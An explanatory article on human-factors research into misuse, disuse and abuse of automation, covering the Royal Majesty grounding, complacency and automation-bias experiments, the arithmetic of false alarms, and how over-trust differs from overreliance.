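# Misuse and disuse of automation: what counts as relying on a machine too much or too little

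## What are use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation?

Misuse of automation means relying on it too much, and disuse means relying on it too little. Both terms come from human factors research, the field that studies how people work with machines. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) used them in this sense in *Humans and Automation*, a review of earlier research, and added two more terms, use and abuse. Later researchers applied the terms to people who take advice from AI. The definitions of misuse and disuse assume that there is a right amount of reliance, but how to determine that amount is still disputed.

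A person who misuses automation in the 1997 sense is usually a well-meaning operator who relies on the machine more than he should. This meaning of misuse doesn't involve malice, and a fraudster who uses a system to do harm may be operating it very competently.

### Automation, trust and reliance

In this literature, automation means that a machine, usually a computer, carries out a function that a person used to perform. The textbook chapter *Automation* quotes a wider definition that also covers functions a person could conceivably perform and machines that do only part of the job.

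Most of the later literature depends on distinguishing trust from reliance, which are easy to confuse. In *Trust in Automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See, two engineers at the University of Iowa, treat trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help a person reach their goals when the result is uncertain and they could lose something. Reliance is a behavior. A person relies on a system when they let it act or let its output shape their own decision. Lee and See explain that trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it. An operator may trust the automation and intend to switch it on, but not have time to do so.

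### The four definitions

Parasuraman and Riley define their terms as follows:

- Use is the "voluntary activation or disengagement of automation by human operators".
- Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead operators to monitor it badly or to make biased decisions.
- Disuse is the neglect or underutilization of automation.
- Abuse is the automating of functions by designers, and the introduction of that automation by managers, "without due regard for the consequences for human performance".

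Operators use, misuse or disuse automation, while designers and managers abuse it before the operator starts work with it. An operator therefore cannot abuse automation in this sense, even by mishandling the equipment.

All four can occur with a delivery van that holds its lane and its distance from the car ahead, and beeps when it detects a likely collision. The driver uses the automation when she switches lane-keeping on for the motorway and off again in town. She misuses it if she answers messages while the van steers itself through roadworks, where it cannot follow the painted lines. Disuse occurs if she turns the collision warning off for good because it has beeped at parked cars so often, and then gets no warning of a cyclist it would have detected. The manufacturer abuses automation if it gives the steering to a computer and leaves the driver to watch it for hours without asking whether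 anyone can do that. The delivery firm does so if it lengthens shifts because the vans now "drive themselves".

The 1997 definition of "use" is narrower than the ordinary meaning. It covers choosing to switch automation on or off, so a pilot who disengages the autopilot is using automation just as much as one who engages it. This definition suits people who run machines and have the authority to switch them on or off, but it is much less suited to people who weigh advice. A doctor who reads a program's suggested diagnosis has nothing to disengage. She must decide how much weight to give the suggestion, and the definition does not obviously cover that decision. Lee and See also describe reliance as engaging or disengaging automation, but they admit that this is a simplification because automation can have many modes and reliance often comes in degrees.

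Calling something misuse or disuse, unlike calling it use, is a judgment, and the definitions don't give a standard for making it. Overreliance means relying on automation more than is proper, but Parasuraman and Riley don't specify the proper level. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, stay close to the original definitions, describing disuse as under-using automated aids and misuse as overly relying on them. Lee and See change the definitions slightly by treating both as failures. They define misuse as the failures that occur when people inadvertently violate critical assumptions and rely on automation inappropriately, and disuse as the failures that occur when people reject what automation can do. The change matters for a captain who never checks his autopilot and always gets home safely, because he may well be over-relying on it, but it is not clear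 that he has had a failure.

### Misuse: the grounding of the Royal Majesty

On the evening of June 10, 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, while sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard. No one was killed or injured, but repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million. For its official report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated how experienced officers, in clear weather and calm seas, could end up 17 nautical miles from where they thought they were.

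The ship had an autopilot that followed a programmed track, corrected for wind and current, and took its position from a GPS receiver. About 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda, the cable to the GPS antenna came apart at its connector. Without satellite data, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the position from the ship's speed and compass heading. This estimate did not account for the wind and sea, which were slowly pushing the ship west.

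The receiver signaled the change. It was designed to give a one-second series of chirps and show the letters SOL and DR on a display about three inches by three and a half. The watch officers knew what the letters meant, but all testified that they had not seen them. The autopilot gave no warning. Its maker, STN Atlas, had not expected a device labeled as GPS to send positions from any source but satellites, so the autopilot kept steering by the estimates as if they were sound.

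An alarm would also sound if the GPS position and the autopilot's own estimate differed by more than 200 meters. On earlier trips it had usually sounded when reception was poor, and the officers had learned to switch the autopilot to a simpler mode until the signal came back. That is a clear example of "use" in the 1997 sense. This time both positions were calculated from the same speed and compass readings, so they agreed almost exactly and the alarm did not sound. The officers plotted the ship's position on a chart every hour, as the master required, but they took the coordinates from the GPS, so the chart repeated its error.

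Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system, showed the correct position at the site of the grounding, and the investigators found no sign that it had malfunctioned earlier. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two systems at 17:00 and 18:00 and found their positions about a mile apart. That is hard to reconcile with the 17-mile error a few hours later. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

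The crew had several more chances to notice the error on the last evening. At about 18:45 the chief officer picked up a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. He could not confirm it by eye because of the glare, but assumed it was the right one. It was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck about 17 miles west of the lanes. The second officer, who took over at 20:00, never saw the next buoy in the series, but he told the master that he had, in part because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported high red lights off the port side, which turned out to be on Nantucket, and later blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged both reports but did not act on them.

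The first item in the NTSB's statement of probable cause is the watch officers' "overreliance on the automated features of the integrated bridge system". Parasuraman and Riley also define misuse as overreliance, in a paper that appeared two months after the Board adopted its report. The case also shows that misuse need not mean using automation too much. Switching the autopilot on was proper, and nobody has suggested that the officers should have steered by hand from Bermuda. Their mistake was to stop checking the display against any independent source.

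Lee and See, who cite the accident as an instance of inappropriate trust, write that the ship drifted off course for 24 hours. The NTSB reports that the crew failed to detect the errant navigation "for more than 34 hours", which roughly matches its own clock times. The ship first lost satellite data at 12:52 on June 9 and grounded at about 22:25 the next day, some 33 and a half hours later. Counting from the departure at noon gives a little over 34. The 24-hour figure may come from the watch officers' description of the first 24 hours of the voyage as uneventful, but the ship was already drifting for nearly all of that time. An error of 17 miles over 33 and a half hours averages about half a knot sideways. At that rate the ship would have drifted 200 meters, the limit at which the alarm was supposed to sound, within a quarter of an hour.

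### Disuse: the paper mill operators

Lee and See take an example of disuse from Shoshana Zuboff's 1988 study of computers in the workplace. They report that some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined their potential benefits. *I wouldn’t bank on IT*, a review of Zuboff's book, describes how the change to computer control affected such workers. They now watched the floors they used to walk on closed-circuit television, and had to build up a mental picture of what the screen stood for. One engineer explained that a dash on the display had to call to mind a room full of pulp, 25 feet square and 24 feet high. But operators at one mill came to use the new systems to replace their guesses about process costs with hard figures.

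The paper mill case is weaker evidence of disuse than the Royal Majesty grounding is of misuse. Lee and See introduce it in a single sentence and give no figures for what the controllers would have saved. The grounding clearly showed that something had gone wrong, whereas a mill running somewhat below its potential looks normal. Rejecting the controllers was disuse only if they would have done better than the operators did without them. That may well be true, but if the controllers were poor, the operators were right to reject them.

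The Royal Majesty grounding, which involved overreliance, also includes a better-documented case of disuse, although the NTSB does not use that term. The ship had an echo sounder with an alarm for shallow water. According to the navigator, the officers normally set it to go off at 3 meters below the keel and turned it down to zero in port, where it would otherwise have sounded continuously. After the accident, investigators found it still set to zero, which nobody had noticed during the voyage. The NTSB estimated that at the usual setting, the alarm might have warned the second officer as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

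### What the scheme was for, and where abuse comes in

Parasuraman and Riley argued that understanding the factors behind each category can lead to better system design, effective training, and sensible policies and procedures. The Royal Majesty fell short on all three. Its GPS receiver had a switch for an external alarm, but nobody had connected one, and the autopilot could not compare the GPS position with the Loran-C position. The second officer's training was three weeks on the job, without a classroom course, a simulator or an exam. The cruise line told its officers to check the ship's position at least every 30 minutes, but did not tell them how or require them to compare the two systems.

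Gaps like these are why the scheme includes abuse, which Parasuraman and Riley claim can promote both misuse and disuse. Designers and managers who automate whatever the technology allows tend to leave the operator with the remaining tasks, which mostly means watching. The NTSB described the same thing on the bridge, where a watch officer who once gathered information and used it to control the ship now passively monitored a system that did both. STN Atlas had warned in its own manual that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked faultlessly. Abuse leads to disuse mainly through false alarms, which Parasuraman and Riley name as a common cause of disuse and often trace to how the alarm's threshold was chosen.

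They claim that abuse *can* do this, and one shipwreck cannot show how often it does. The NTSB listed the officers' overreliance among the probable causes, along with the cruise line's failure to train its officers and deficiencies in the bridge system's design and operating procedures, though it did not mention abuse. But abuse is unlikely to explain everything that happened on the bridge. Poor design may help to explain why an officer did not notice two abbreviations on a small display, but it is a much weaker explanation for why an officer told the master that he had seen a buoy when he had not.

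## What leads people to misuse or disuse automation?

Accident investigators can establish that a crew stopped checking its instruments, but they can rarely establish why, because they can't repeat the voyage with one thing changed. Psychologists have therefore looked for the causes in laboratories, where they vary how often a machine fails or when it gives its answer and record what people do. Some of the causes they propose lead mainly to misuse and others mainly to disuse. Misjudging how well the machine performs compared with oneself can lead to either.

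### Monitoring failure

People who have to watch a usually reliable machine while doing something else tend to watch it less and less. NASA's reporting system for aviation incidents has a category for this called "complacency". Automation researchers now use the word to mean checking an automated system less than its known failures call for. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested 40 people on a flight simulation on a personal computer and presented, in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, what they considered the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes in detail what appears to be the main experiment, with 24 of those people.

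Each participant did two tasks by hand. They used a joystick to keep a target in the center of a window, and they switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at a set level. A computer routine did a third task, watching four gauges for pointers that drifted away from the center. When the routine caught a fault, a red light came on and the routine fixed the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, the green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had to notice the pointer and press a key before the fault cleared itself, ten seconds after it began.

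Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. In one group, the routine's reliability stayed constant. It caught 14 faults per block (87.5%) for half the group and 9 (56.25%) for the other half, leaving participants to catch the remaining 2 or 7 themselves. In the other group, its reliability switched between these two levels every ten minutes.

The groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but in every later block the people with the changeable routine caught significantly more of the faults the routine missed. Their detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's rate stayed low. Both groups had caught faults at similarly high rates in practice sessions, when they watched the gauges without help, so the constant group could evidently do the task but had largely stopped doing it. The experimenters switched the routine off for the last 20 minutes,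 and the constant group improved but still caught fewer faults than the other group.

Within the constant group, people whose routine missed seven faults in sixteen were not significantly more watchful than people whose routine missed two, which surprised the researchers. The number of misses also cannot explain why the group with the changeable routine did better, because that routine caught about 72% of faults on average, which is between the two constant levels.

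Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted the result from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device when they first meet it and keep that view if the device continues to behave the same way. On this view, people can't form a fixed view of a routine that changes every ten minutes. The detection rates also fit a later suggestion by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, reported by Dzindolet and colleagues, that both groups may have started with equal trust and that the fluctuations reduced it in one of them.

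The instructions may also have contributed to the low rate in the constant group. The experimenters told everyone to focus on the joystick and the fuel because the gauges would be automated. They added that the routine was not completely reliable and that participants had to catch whatever it missed. Somebody who mainly heard the first part would neglect the gauges without really being complacent. But both groups heard the same instructions, so the instructions cannot explain the difference between them.

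The effect seems to occur only when people have other tasks to do at the same time. In a test by Parasuraman and colleagues, people who had only the gauges to watch caught the faults the automation missed very efficiently, and changes in reliability had no effect. Dzindolet and colleagues' explanation is that each extra task increases the effort of doing any one of them by hand. This leaves open whether checking less was a mistake or a sensible way to divide one's attention, though the people who caught more faults did no worse on the joystick or fuel tasks.

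It is less clear whether a more visible warning would help. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman found that making the signs of failure more or less conspicuous did not change the result, yet Parasuraman and Riley list conspicuous indicators among the factors that affect monitoring. The experiments used routines that failed at least twice every ten minutes. The 1992 report suggests, by extrapolation, that complacency could matter just as much with automation that is at least 99% reliable, which is closer to what a ship's officer or pilot uses.

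### Automation bias

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka coined the term "automation bias" in 1996 to describe how people making decisions use a machine's cue as a shortcut instead of looking for and weighing information themselves. The shortcut saves effort and often gives the right answer, but when the machine is wrong, it leads to two kinds of error. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, and a commission error when they follow its wrong instruction or advice.

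The Royal Majesty's officers made an omission error when their autopilot gave no warning. Dzindolet and colleagues open their report with an accident closer to a commission error. In December 1995, the crew of an American Airlines Boeing 757 was descending through a valley toward Cali, Colombia, and typed part of the code for a navigation beacon near the city into the flight computer. The computer listed the matching beacons, and the crew picked the first, as they were used to doing. They treated the order of the list as advice, though the computer had not exactly recommended any beacon. The one they picked was in Bogotá, behind them, and the aircraft turned toward it and hit a mountain.

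Layton, Smith and McCoy tested the same tendency with pilots in 1994. They gave some pilots a poor flight plan produced by an automated aid, and many of these pilots explored fewer alternatives than pilots who had received no plan. Seeing a plan on the screen was enough to reduce their search, even without being convinced that the plan was good.

The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that automation bias occurs in experts as well as beginners, affects teams as well as individuals, and persists despite training and instructions. The review treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping, with attention central to both. That seems right, at least for omission errors. An officer who misses a fault because no alarm sounded has both failed to monitor and taken the silence as a sign that nothing was wrong, and it is hard to say which caused the error.

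Dzindolet and colleagues expect people to use a human adviser's answer as a shortcut in the same way, in which case the bias has little to do with automation as such. They also point out that a tendency to follow a machine's cues cannot explain disuse, so something else must lead people to ignore them.

### Trust and self-confidence

Operators who can choose between manual and automatic control have to judge how well the machine would do and how well they would do themselves. John Lee and Neville Moray studied this choice in experiments published in 1992 and 1994. Participants ran a simulated orange juice pasteurization plant for two hours a day over three days. They could run each of its three subsystems by hand or leave it to an automatic controller, and could switch whenever they liked. One subsystem failed from time to time under either kind of control. After each session, participants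 rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control.

*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) describes four such experiments. The effect of a fault on trust spread over several trials. Lee predicted whether people left a controller on from their trust, their self-confidence and their standing preference for manual or automatic control. This model accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in the use of the three controllers. The preferences matched people's general attitudes toward automation.

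Those figures are high for a psychological model, but they don't show that trust accounted for most of the fit. Dzindolet and colleagues report that participants rarely changed their minds within a session, even after a failure. Time-series models like Lee's typically predict a person's next choice partly from the previous one. When people seldom switch, habit and personal preference alone could produce a good fit.

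Comparing trust with self-confidence can simply explain how the same operator might misuse one machine and disuse another. Suppose an operator keeps juice at the right temperature 80% of the time by hand, while the controller manages 90%. If he thinks he manages 95%, he will take over and do worse, which is disuse. Now suppose another controller manages only 70%, but he thinks it manages 97%. He will leave it on when he should take over, which is misuse. To avoid both errors, he only needs to judge correctly whether he or the controller does better, even if his estimates of each are wrong.

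Dzindolet and colleagues build their framework around this comparison, and they expect people to misjudge both sides of it. People tend to overrate their own performance and, at first, to expect too much of machines. In one experiment, participants were told that an aid was not perfect and then predicted how many errors it would make on 200 trials. They predicted about 14 errors on average when the aid was a computer program, and about 46 when it was the previous participant.

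The framework also implies that making a machine more reliable won't increase its use until the operator believes that it does better than he does. Dzindolet and colleagues use this to explain why reliability affected reliance in some experiments but not in others, including the one with the four gauges. This explanation might be correct, but it could fit almost any result unless the experimenter also measures what people believed about the machine and about themselves.

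At least one related result from the simulated plant has failed to replicate. Bonnie Muir and Moray reported in 1996 that trust in a machine starts from faith and only later comes to depend on the machine's dependability and predictability. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, followed the same procedure with undergraduates and found that dependability, rather than faith, best predicted overall trust. FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records the attempt as failed. This failure does not bear directly on the finding that people weigh trust against self-confidence, but it is a reason to try to replicate that finding too.

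In Lee's fourth experiment, operators checked the controllers they distrusted more often than the ones they trusted. Trust can therefore affect how closely people watch a machine, even if they never switch it off.

### False alarms

People who distrust an alarm often have good reason to, based on experience. Parasuraman and Riley blame false alarms on the thresholds designers choose, and designers often choose them without considering the base rate, which is how common the hazard is.

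Suppose that a hazard is present in 1 of every 1,000 cases. The alarm sounds in 99% of the cases with a hazard and in 5% of the cases without one. In 100,000 cases, this happens:

| | Hazard | No hazard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm sounds | 99 | 4,995 | 5,094 |
| Alarm stays silent | 1 | 94,905 | 94,906 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The chance that an alarm is real is 99 in 5,094, or about 2 in 100. Written as a formula, with Bayes' theorem:

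P(hazard | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.001) / (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) ≈ 0.019

An operator may find that 98 out of 100 alarms are wrong even when the system catches 99% of hazards, as its manufacturer advertises. Catching every hazard would hardly help, since only about 2% of alarms would be real. To make half of the alarms real, the designer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.1%. With the same sensor, that requires raising the threshold, which causes the system to miss more hazards.

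Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) apply this reasoning to cars in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*. Crashes are so rare that even a sensitive warning system with a low false-alarm rate will sound mostly when no crash is coming.

The operator in the example gets about 50 false alarms for every real one. Answering each one takes a little time or attention. When he ignores one, there are almost never any consequences, so he comes to believe that ignoring them is harmless. Switching the alarm off also spares him the noise. The officers of the Royal Majesty silenced their echo sounder in port for a similar reason.

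Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, 138 undergraduates worked on a demanding task while responding to alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. "Probability matching" means responding to about the same share of alarms as one expects to be true. This is a poor compromise, because a person who cannot tell true alarms from false ones and responds to a quarter of them will miss three quarters of the real hazards and still waste time on false alarms. If people did the same with the 2% alarm above, they would ignore about 98 of every 100 real warnings, though the study did not test an alarm that unreliable.

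Ignoring such an alarm is not always disuse. If answering it prevents the harm, it is worth answering whenever the harm would be more than about 51 times as bad as the disruption of answering. Glancing at the road is a very minor burden compared with a collision, so a driver should tolerate many false warnings. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* makes the same case for fire alarms, most of which are false. But an operator who has to stop a production line at every alarm to prevent a minor defect may be right to leave the alarm off.

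Telling people how trustworthy an alarm is can reduce the cry-wolf effect, according to an experiment by James Bliss and colleagues that Dzindolet and colleagues cite. The designer can also change the alarm's threshold. Robert Sorkin and David Woods calculated in 1985 that the threshold at which an alarm performs best on its own differs from the one at which the alarm and its operator perform best together.

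### Getting the machine's verdict before or after one's own

Dzindolet and colleagues found both misuse and disuse using almost the same task. They showed students about 200 slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post in Oklahoma, each for about three quarters of a second. Roughly half of the slides contained one soldier, camouflaged to varying degrees. The students had to say whether a soldier was there, with help from a "contrast detector", a program that supposedly scanned each slide for signs of a person.

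In one experiment, students saw the detector's answer after each slide, either the word "present" with a red circle or "absent" with a green one, and then took as long as they liked to give their own. The detector was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the group, and each group knew its detector's figure. The students' error rate was .27 when the detector was wrong and .13 when it was right. The researchers estimated these rates with signal detection theory, a method for analyzing yes-or-no judgments, rather than simply counting mistakes. They took the .27 as a measure of misuse and the .13 as a measure of disuse, and concluded that misuse was more common, although it is debatable whether such figures show any fault in the students. The pattern was the same however reliable the detector was.

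In further experiments, students gave their answer and rated their confidence in it before learning what the detector had concluded. After all the slides, some of them also learned how many errors they and the detector had made. The students then chose whether their own answers or the detector's would count on ten randomly chosen slides, earning 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer. Of those who had learned that the detector was far better than they were, 81% still chose their own answers. In a similar experiment by Moes and colleagues, 67% of students ignored an aid that had made half as many errors as they had.

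The timing could plausibly produce this reversal. A student who has glimpsed a slide for less than a second and then sees the detector's verdict of "present" can accept it without much thought, and may even come to believe that she saw something. She has not yet given an answer that the verdict could contradict. If she has to answer first, the detector can no longer save her any effort. She has also committed to an answer, so she may see each disagreement as the detector's mistake. Dzindolet and colleagues make only part of this argument, that a late verdict removes the opportunity for automation bias. They accept that something else must explain why people then leaned the other way.

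The students' written reasons explain their choices a little. In one experiment, almost a quarter said they trusted the detector less than themselves. Others thought it fairer to earn a reward by their own work; 17% gave this reason when the aid was a program, and 44% when it was another person. Little money was at stake. The coupons were worth $5 at most, and a student who made 20 errors in 100 would have given up about 50 cents, on average, by refusing a detector that made 10. Among students whose detector had done about as well as they had, 71% explained that they would not earn more by relying on it. They were right, so keeping their own answers was not disuse.

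The experiments also differed in several ways besides timing. When the detector's verdict came first, students judged each slide separately and could combine the verdict with what they had seen. When it came last, they made one all-or-nothing choice about answers they had already given, with money at stake and, for some, a score in front of them. The researchers measured misuse by error rates and disuse by the share of people who rejected the detector, which are not on the same scale.

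The money is a particular problem because Dzindolet and colleagues make conflicting predictions about its effect. Their framework implies that people who care more about the result will work harder and rely on the machine less, which makes disuse more likely. They mention Gulf War soldiers who reported turning off their automated systems. Yet they also predict that larger rewards would have reduced disuse among the students. None of these experiments varied the reward, so we cannot tell from them which prediction is right. They also do not isolate the effect of timing. To do that, an experimenter would have to show the verdict early to some people and late to others, let everyone give a final answer after seeing it, and keep the rewards and scoring the same.

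## Is over-trust the same as overreliance?

Over-trust is an attitude, while overreliance is a behavior. A person over-trusts a system when she expects more of it than it can do. She over-relies on it when she lets it act or follows its output more than is warranted. The two often occur together, but each can occur without the other.

### How trust came into the definitions

Under the 1997 definitions, an operator misuses automation by relying on it too much, whatever he thinks of it. Seven years later, Lee and See tied misuse and disuse to the operator's attitude, arguing that both depend partly on calibration, meaning how well a person's trust matches what the automation can do. They connect misuse with over-trust, which is trust that exceeds the system's capabilities, and disuse with distrust, which in their terms is trust that falls short of those capabilities. A label in their diagram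 describes over-trust as "leading to misuse", but the caption has the weaker "may lead to misuse", which the rest of their argument supports.

Abuse doesn't fit naturally into this account, because a manager who automates a job without thinking about the people who do it has not necessarily trusted the machine too much. Lee and See therefore take only misuse and disuse from the older scheme. This shifts attention from the designer's decisions to the operator's state of mind. They still want designers to provide displays and training that help operators judge the automation correctly, but the problem to correct is now the operator's trust.

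Lee and See's restatement also narrows misuse, because it covers only people who violate critical assumptions *inadvertently*. Parasuraman and Riley's definition includes an operator who knows that a machine is unreliable and leaves it running anyway, but Lee and See's, read literally, does not.

Trust can also be wrong in ways that a single comparison with capability would miss. Lee and See use "resolution" for how finely a person's trust distinguishes between better and worse automation. An operator with poor resolution might trust a controller that works 60% of the time almost as much as one that works 95% of the time. They use "specificity" for how far trust attaches to a particular function or moment rather than to the whole system. Someone whose trust in a device is about right over many years can still over-trust it on the day it fails. The officers on the Royal Majesty were right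 to trust the GPS receiver until the cable came apart and it lost satellite data. They did not notice, so they had no reason to adjust their trust.

### From belief to behavior

Before Lee and See, some researchers had defined trust as an expectation, others as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, and a few as the vulnerable position a person ends up in. Lee and See sort out these definitions using a framework from Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions shape behavior.

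A hospital pharmacist uses a program to check prescriptions for dangerous combinations of drugs. She *believes* the program has caught every dangerous combination so far. Her *attitude*, that she can count on it, is trust in Lee and See's sense. She *intends* to let it check the next prescription. Her *behavior*, handing over the medicine without looking anything up, is reliance.

Other factors can affect each step. The pharmacist's beliefs depend on what she has seen and heard about the program. Her intention also depends on her workload, her confidence in her own knowledge, and the effort of starting the program. Even if she intends to use it, she may not have time. Trust therefore influences reliance but does not fully determine it. The operators of the simulated pasteurization plant, for example, weighed their trust in a controller against their confidence in themselves.

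Distinguishing trust from reliance also prevents a mistake in experiments. If trust meant reliance, a researcher who saw an operator leave a controller switched off would have to record low trust, even if the operator trusted the controller completely but was too busy to switch it on.

Researchers still use "trust" for more than one of these steps. In *Trust Us*, Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024) compared the two definitions that studies of trust in AI cite most often. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, while Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which is an intention. Wisniewski and colleagues argue that the definitions are compatible because each describes a different step. In their model, a person weighs how trustworthy a system seems against the risk of managing without it, then decides whether to use it. Other researchers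 measure the intention under a separate name. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a study of decision support in industrial tasks, uses "intended reliance" for how willing participants say they are to rely on a system for later decisions.

### The four combinations

Suppose that the pharmacist's program is dependable with older drugs but misses many dangerous combinations that involve new ones. A prescription for a new drug arrives. Depending on what she thinks of the program and what she does, there are four possibilities:

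| | She over-relies on the program | She does not over-rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| **She over-trusts it** | She thinks the program catches everything, so she hands over the drug without looking it up. | She thinks the program catches everything and wants to use it, but the patient can't wait for it to start. She checks a reference card instead. |
| **She does not over-trust it** | She knows that the program often misses problems with new drugs. At the end of a double shift, she is too tired to look this one up and hands it over anyway. | She knows that the program often misses problems with new drugs, so she looks this one up. |

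In the top right cell, only the pharmacist's lack of time protects the patient. Her opinion of the program has not changed, so she will probably over-rely on it the next time she has a few minutes to spare. Over-trust is still worth correcting in such a case, even though it has done no harm yet.

Tiredness is only one way to end up in the bottom left cell. Her employer might require her to hand over everything the program has cleared, or she might have a long queue and find checking too much effort. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) mentions simple error and the wish to avoid responsibility for a decision as causes of overreliance besides too much trust. A pharmacist who doubts the program may still follow it because she expects others to blame the program if something goes wrong. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose between AI advisers,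 cites earlier findings that people may accept advice despite reservations about the system. It also cites evidence that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. They may then be trusting their own opinion more than the machine.

The claim that over-trust causes overreliance is informative only if researchers measure the two separately. Arguing that the tired pharmacist must have trusted the program enough at that moment because she handed over the drug infers her trust from her behavior. If every case of overreliance counts as proof of over-trust, no observation could show that overreliance had another cause.

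Wisniewski and colleagues give a more everyday example of the same cell. A driver has left enough time for her usual route to work and will most likely arrive slightly early if she stays on it. Her outdated navigation system recommends local roads based on current traffic, which may have changed by the time she gets there. She judges the system accurately but has little confidence in her own sense of the traffic, so she follows the system's recommendation. Wisniewski and colleagues call this "inappropriate trust" because they use "trust" for the decision to use a system. In Lee and See's terms, she has not over-trusted the system, because her opinion of it was correct and her mistake was about the alternative.

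They suggest that risk aversion could also lead her to follow the system, again without misjudging how good it is. This is less convincing, because they describe the usual route as the more predictable of the two. A risk-averse driver would seem to have more reason to stay on it.

### A wrong assessment or a wrong choice

Toshiyuki Inagaki, a risk engineer at the University of Tsukuba, argues in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour* (2011) that over-trust and overreliance shouldn't be treated as synonyms because they involve separate decisions. Over-trust is a wrong diagnosis, in which the driver concludes that a system is trustworthy when it isn't, while overreliance is a wrong choice of action, in which the driver decides to rely on the system because of that diagnosis.

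A driver can mistakenly judge a system to be trustworthy in several ways. He may assume that because it has handled every situation so far, it will handle any other. He may not have read the manual and think this doesn't matter. Or he may see the car do something he can't explain and assume there is a good reason for it.

For Inagaki, whether over-trust then leads to overreliance depends on what the driver would gain by relying on the system and whether he could step in if it went wrong. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead, clearly benefits the driver, who can stretch his legs or concentrate on finding his way. He also usually has time to take over. Because he sees the system work every day, he may come to expect too much of it in a situation that only looks familiar, and this over-trust can easily turn into overreliance.

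Emergency braking is Inagaki's example of over-trust without overreliance. The system he describes first tightens the seat belt and warns the driver, then brakes if the driver responds too late. Most drivers have never seen it work, though some may still trust it too much. But an emergency lasts only a few seconds, so the driver has no time to do anything useful with the attention he would save by relying on the system, or to correct it if it fails. Inagaki therefore thinks even a driver who over-trusts the system would not risk his life by relying on it.

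The distinction had practical consequences in Japan. At the time, this kind of system was limited to reducing collision damage, because regulators feared that drivers would stop watching the road if the car could take every safety action for them. If Inagaki is right that over-trust would not lead to overreliance here, the restriction gave up some protection for little benefit. He mentions that elderly drivers in particular might miss out on that protection.

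However, his argument counts only what a driver could gain during the emergency itself. A driver who believes that the car will brake for him may start reading messages on a quiet road, long before anything goes wrong, and he benefits from this on every trip. He never has to decide to let the car handle a particular emergency. Inagaki describes a similar effect with warning systems, where a driver may take silence to mean that no car is approaching from behind a building. It is not obvious why drivers would treat automatic braking differently, but Inagaki does not test whether they do.

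His definition of overreliance also rules out the bottom left cell of the table. If overreliance always comes from over-trust, the tired pharmacist has not over-relied on her program, and neither has the driver with the outdated navigation system. This usage is consistent, but it settles by definition whether over-trust is always the cause, which researchers could investigate. It also leaves us without a word for relying on a system too much while knowing its faults. It seems better to call that overreliance too and treat over-trust as one possible cause.

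### Distrust, mistrust and under-trust

The words for too little trust are less settled. Lee and See define distrust as trust that falls short of what the automation can do, so for them it is always a mistake. For Wisniewski and colleagues, distrust is a decision not to trust, which may or may not be appropriate. They would say that a driver who rightly ignores a bad navigation system shows appropriate distrust, whereas under Lee and See's definition she shows none, because her low trust matches a poor system.

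"Under-trust" avoids this ambiguity because the word itself implies too little trust. In *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2024) use it alongside "over-trust" and describe the pair as one of the major reasons for disuse and misuse of AI. They also write of "the issue of mistrust in automated systems", but "mistrust" could mean either too little trust or trust in the wrong things, so it is best avoided unless the writer defines it.

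Like over-trust and overreliance, under-trust and underreliance can occur separately. An operator who rightly trusts a controller but has no time to switch it on may under-rely on it without under-trusting it. Another may under-trust a good controller but use it anyway because his employer insists. Lee and See also mention cases where engaging the automation takes more effort than it is worth. An operator who leaves it off for that reason may be relying on it as much as he should.

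### How closely trust and reliance track each other

Over-trust and overreliance do not seem to be the same, because people who trust automation more do not necessarily rely on it more. Patton and Wickens (2024) reach this conclusion in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, which uses "dependence" for what other researchers call reliance. They reviewed studies of the correlation between the two and found that, on average, it was "quite low" across people. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, names other contributors to dependence on automation that is always present, including its accuracy, the difficulty of the task, and the person's earlier experience with it.

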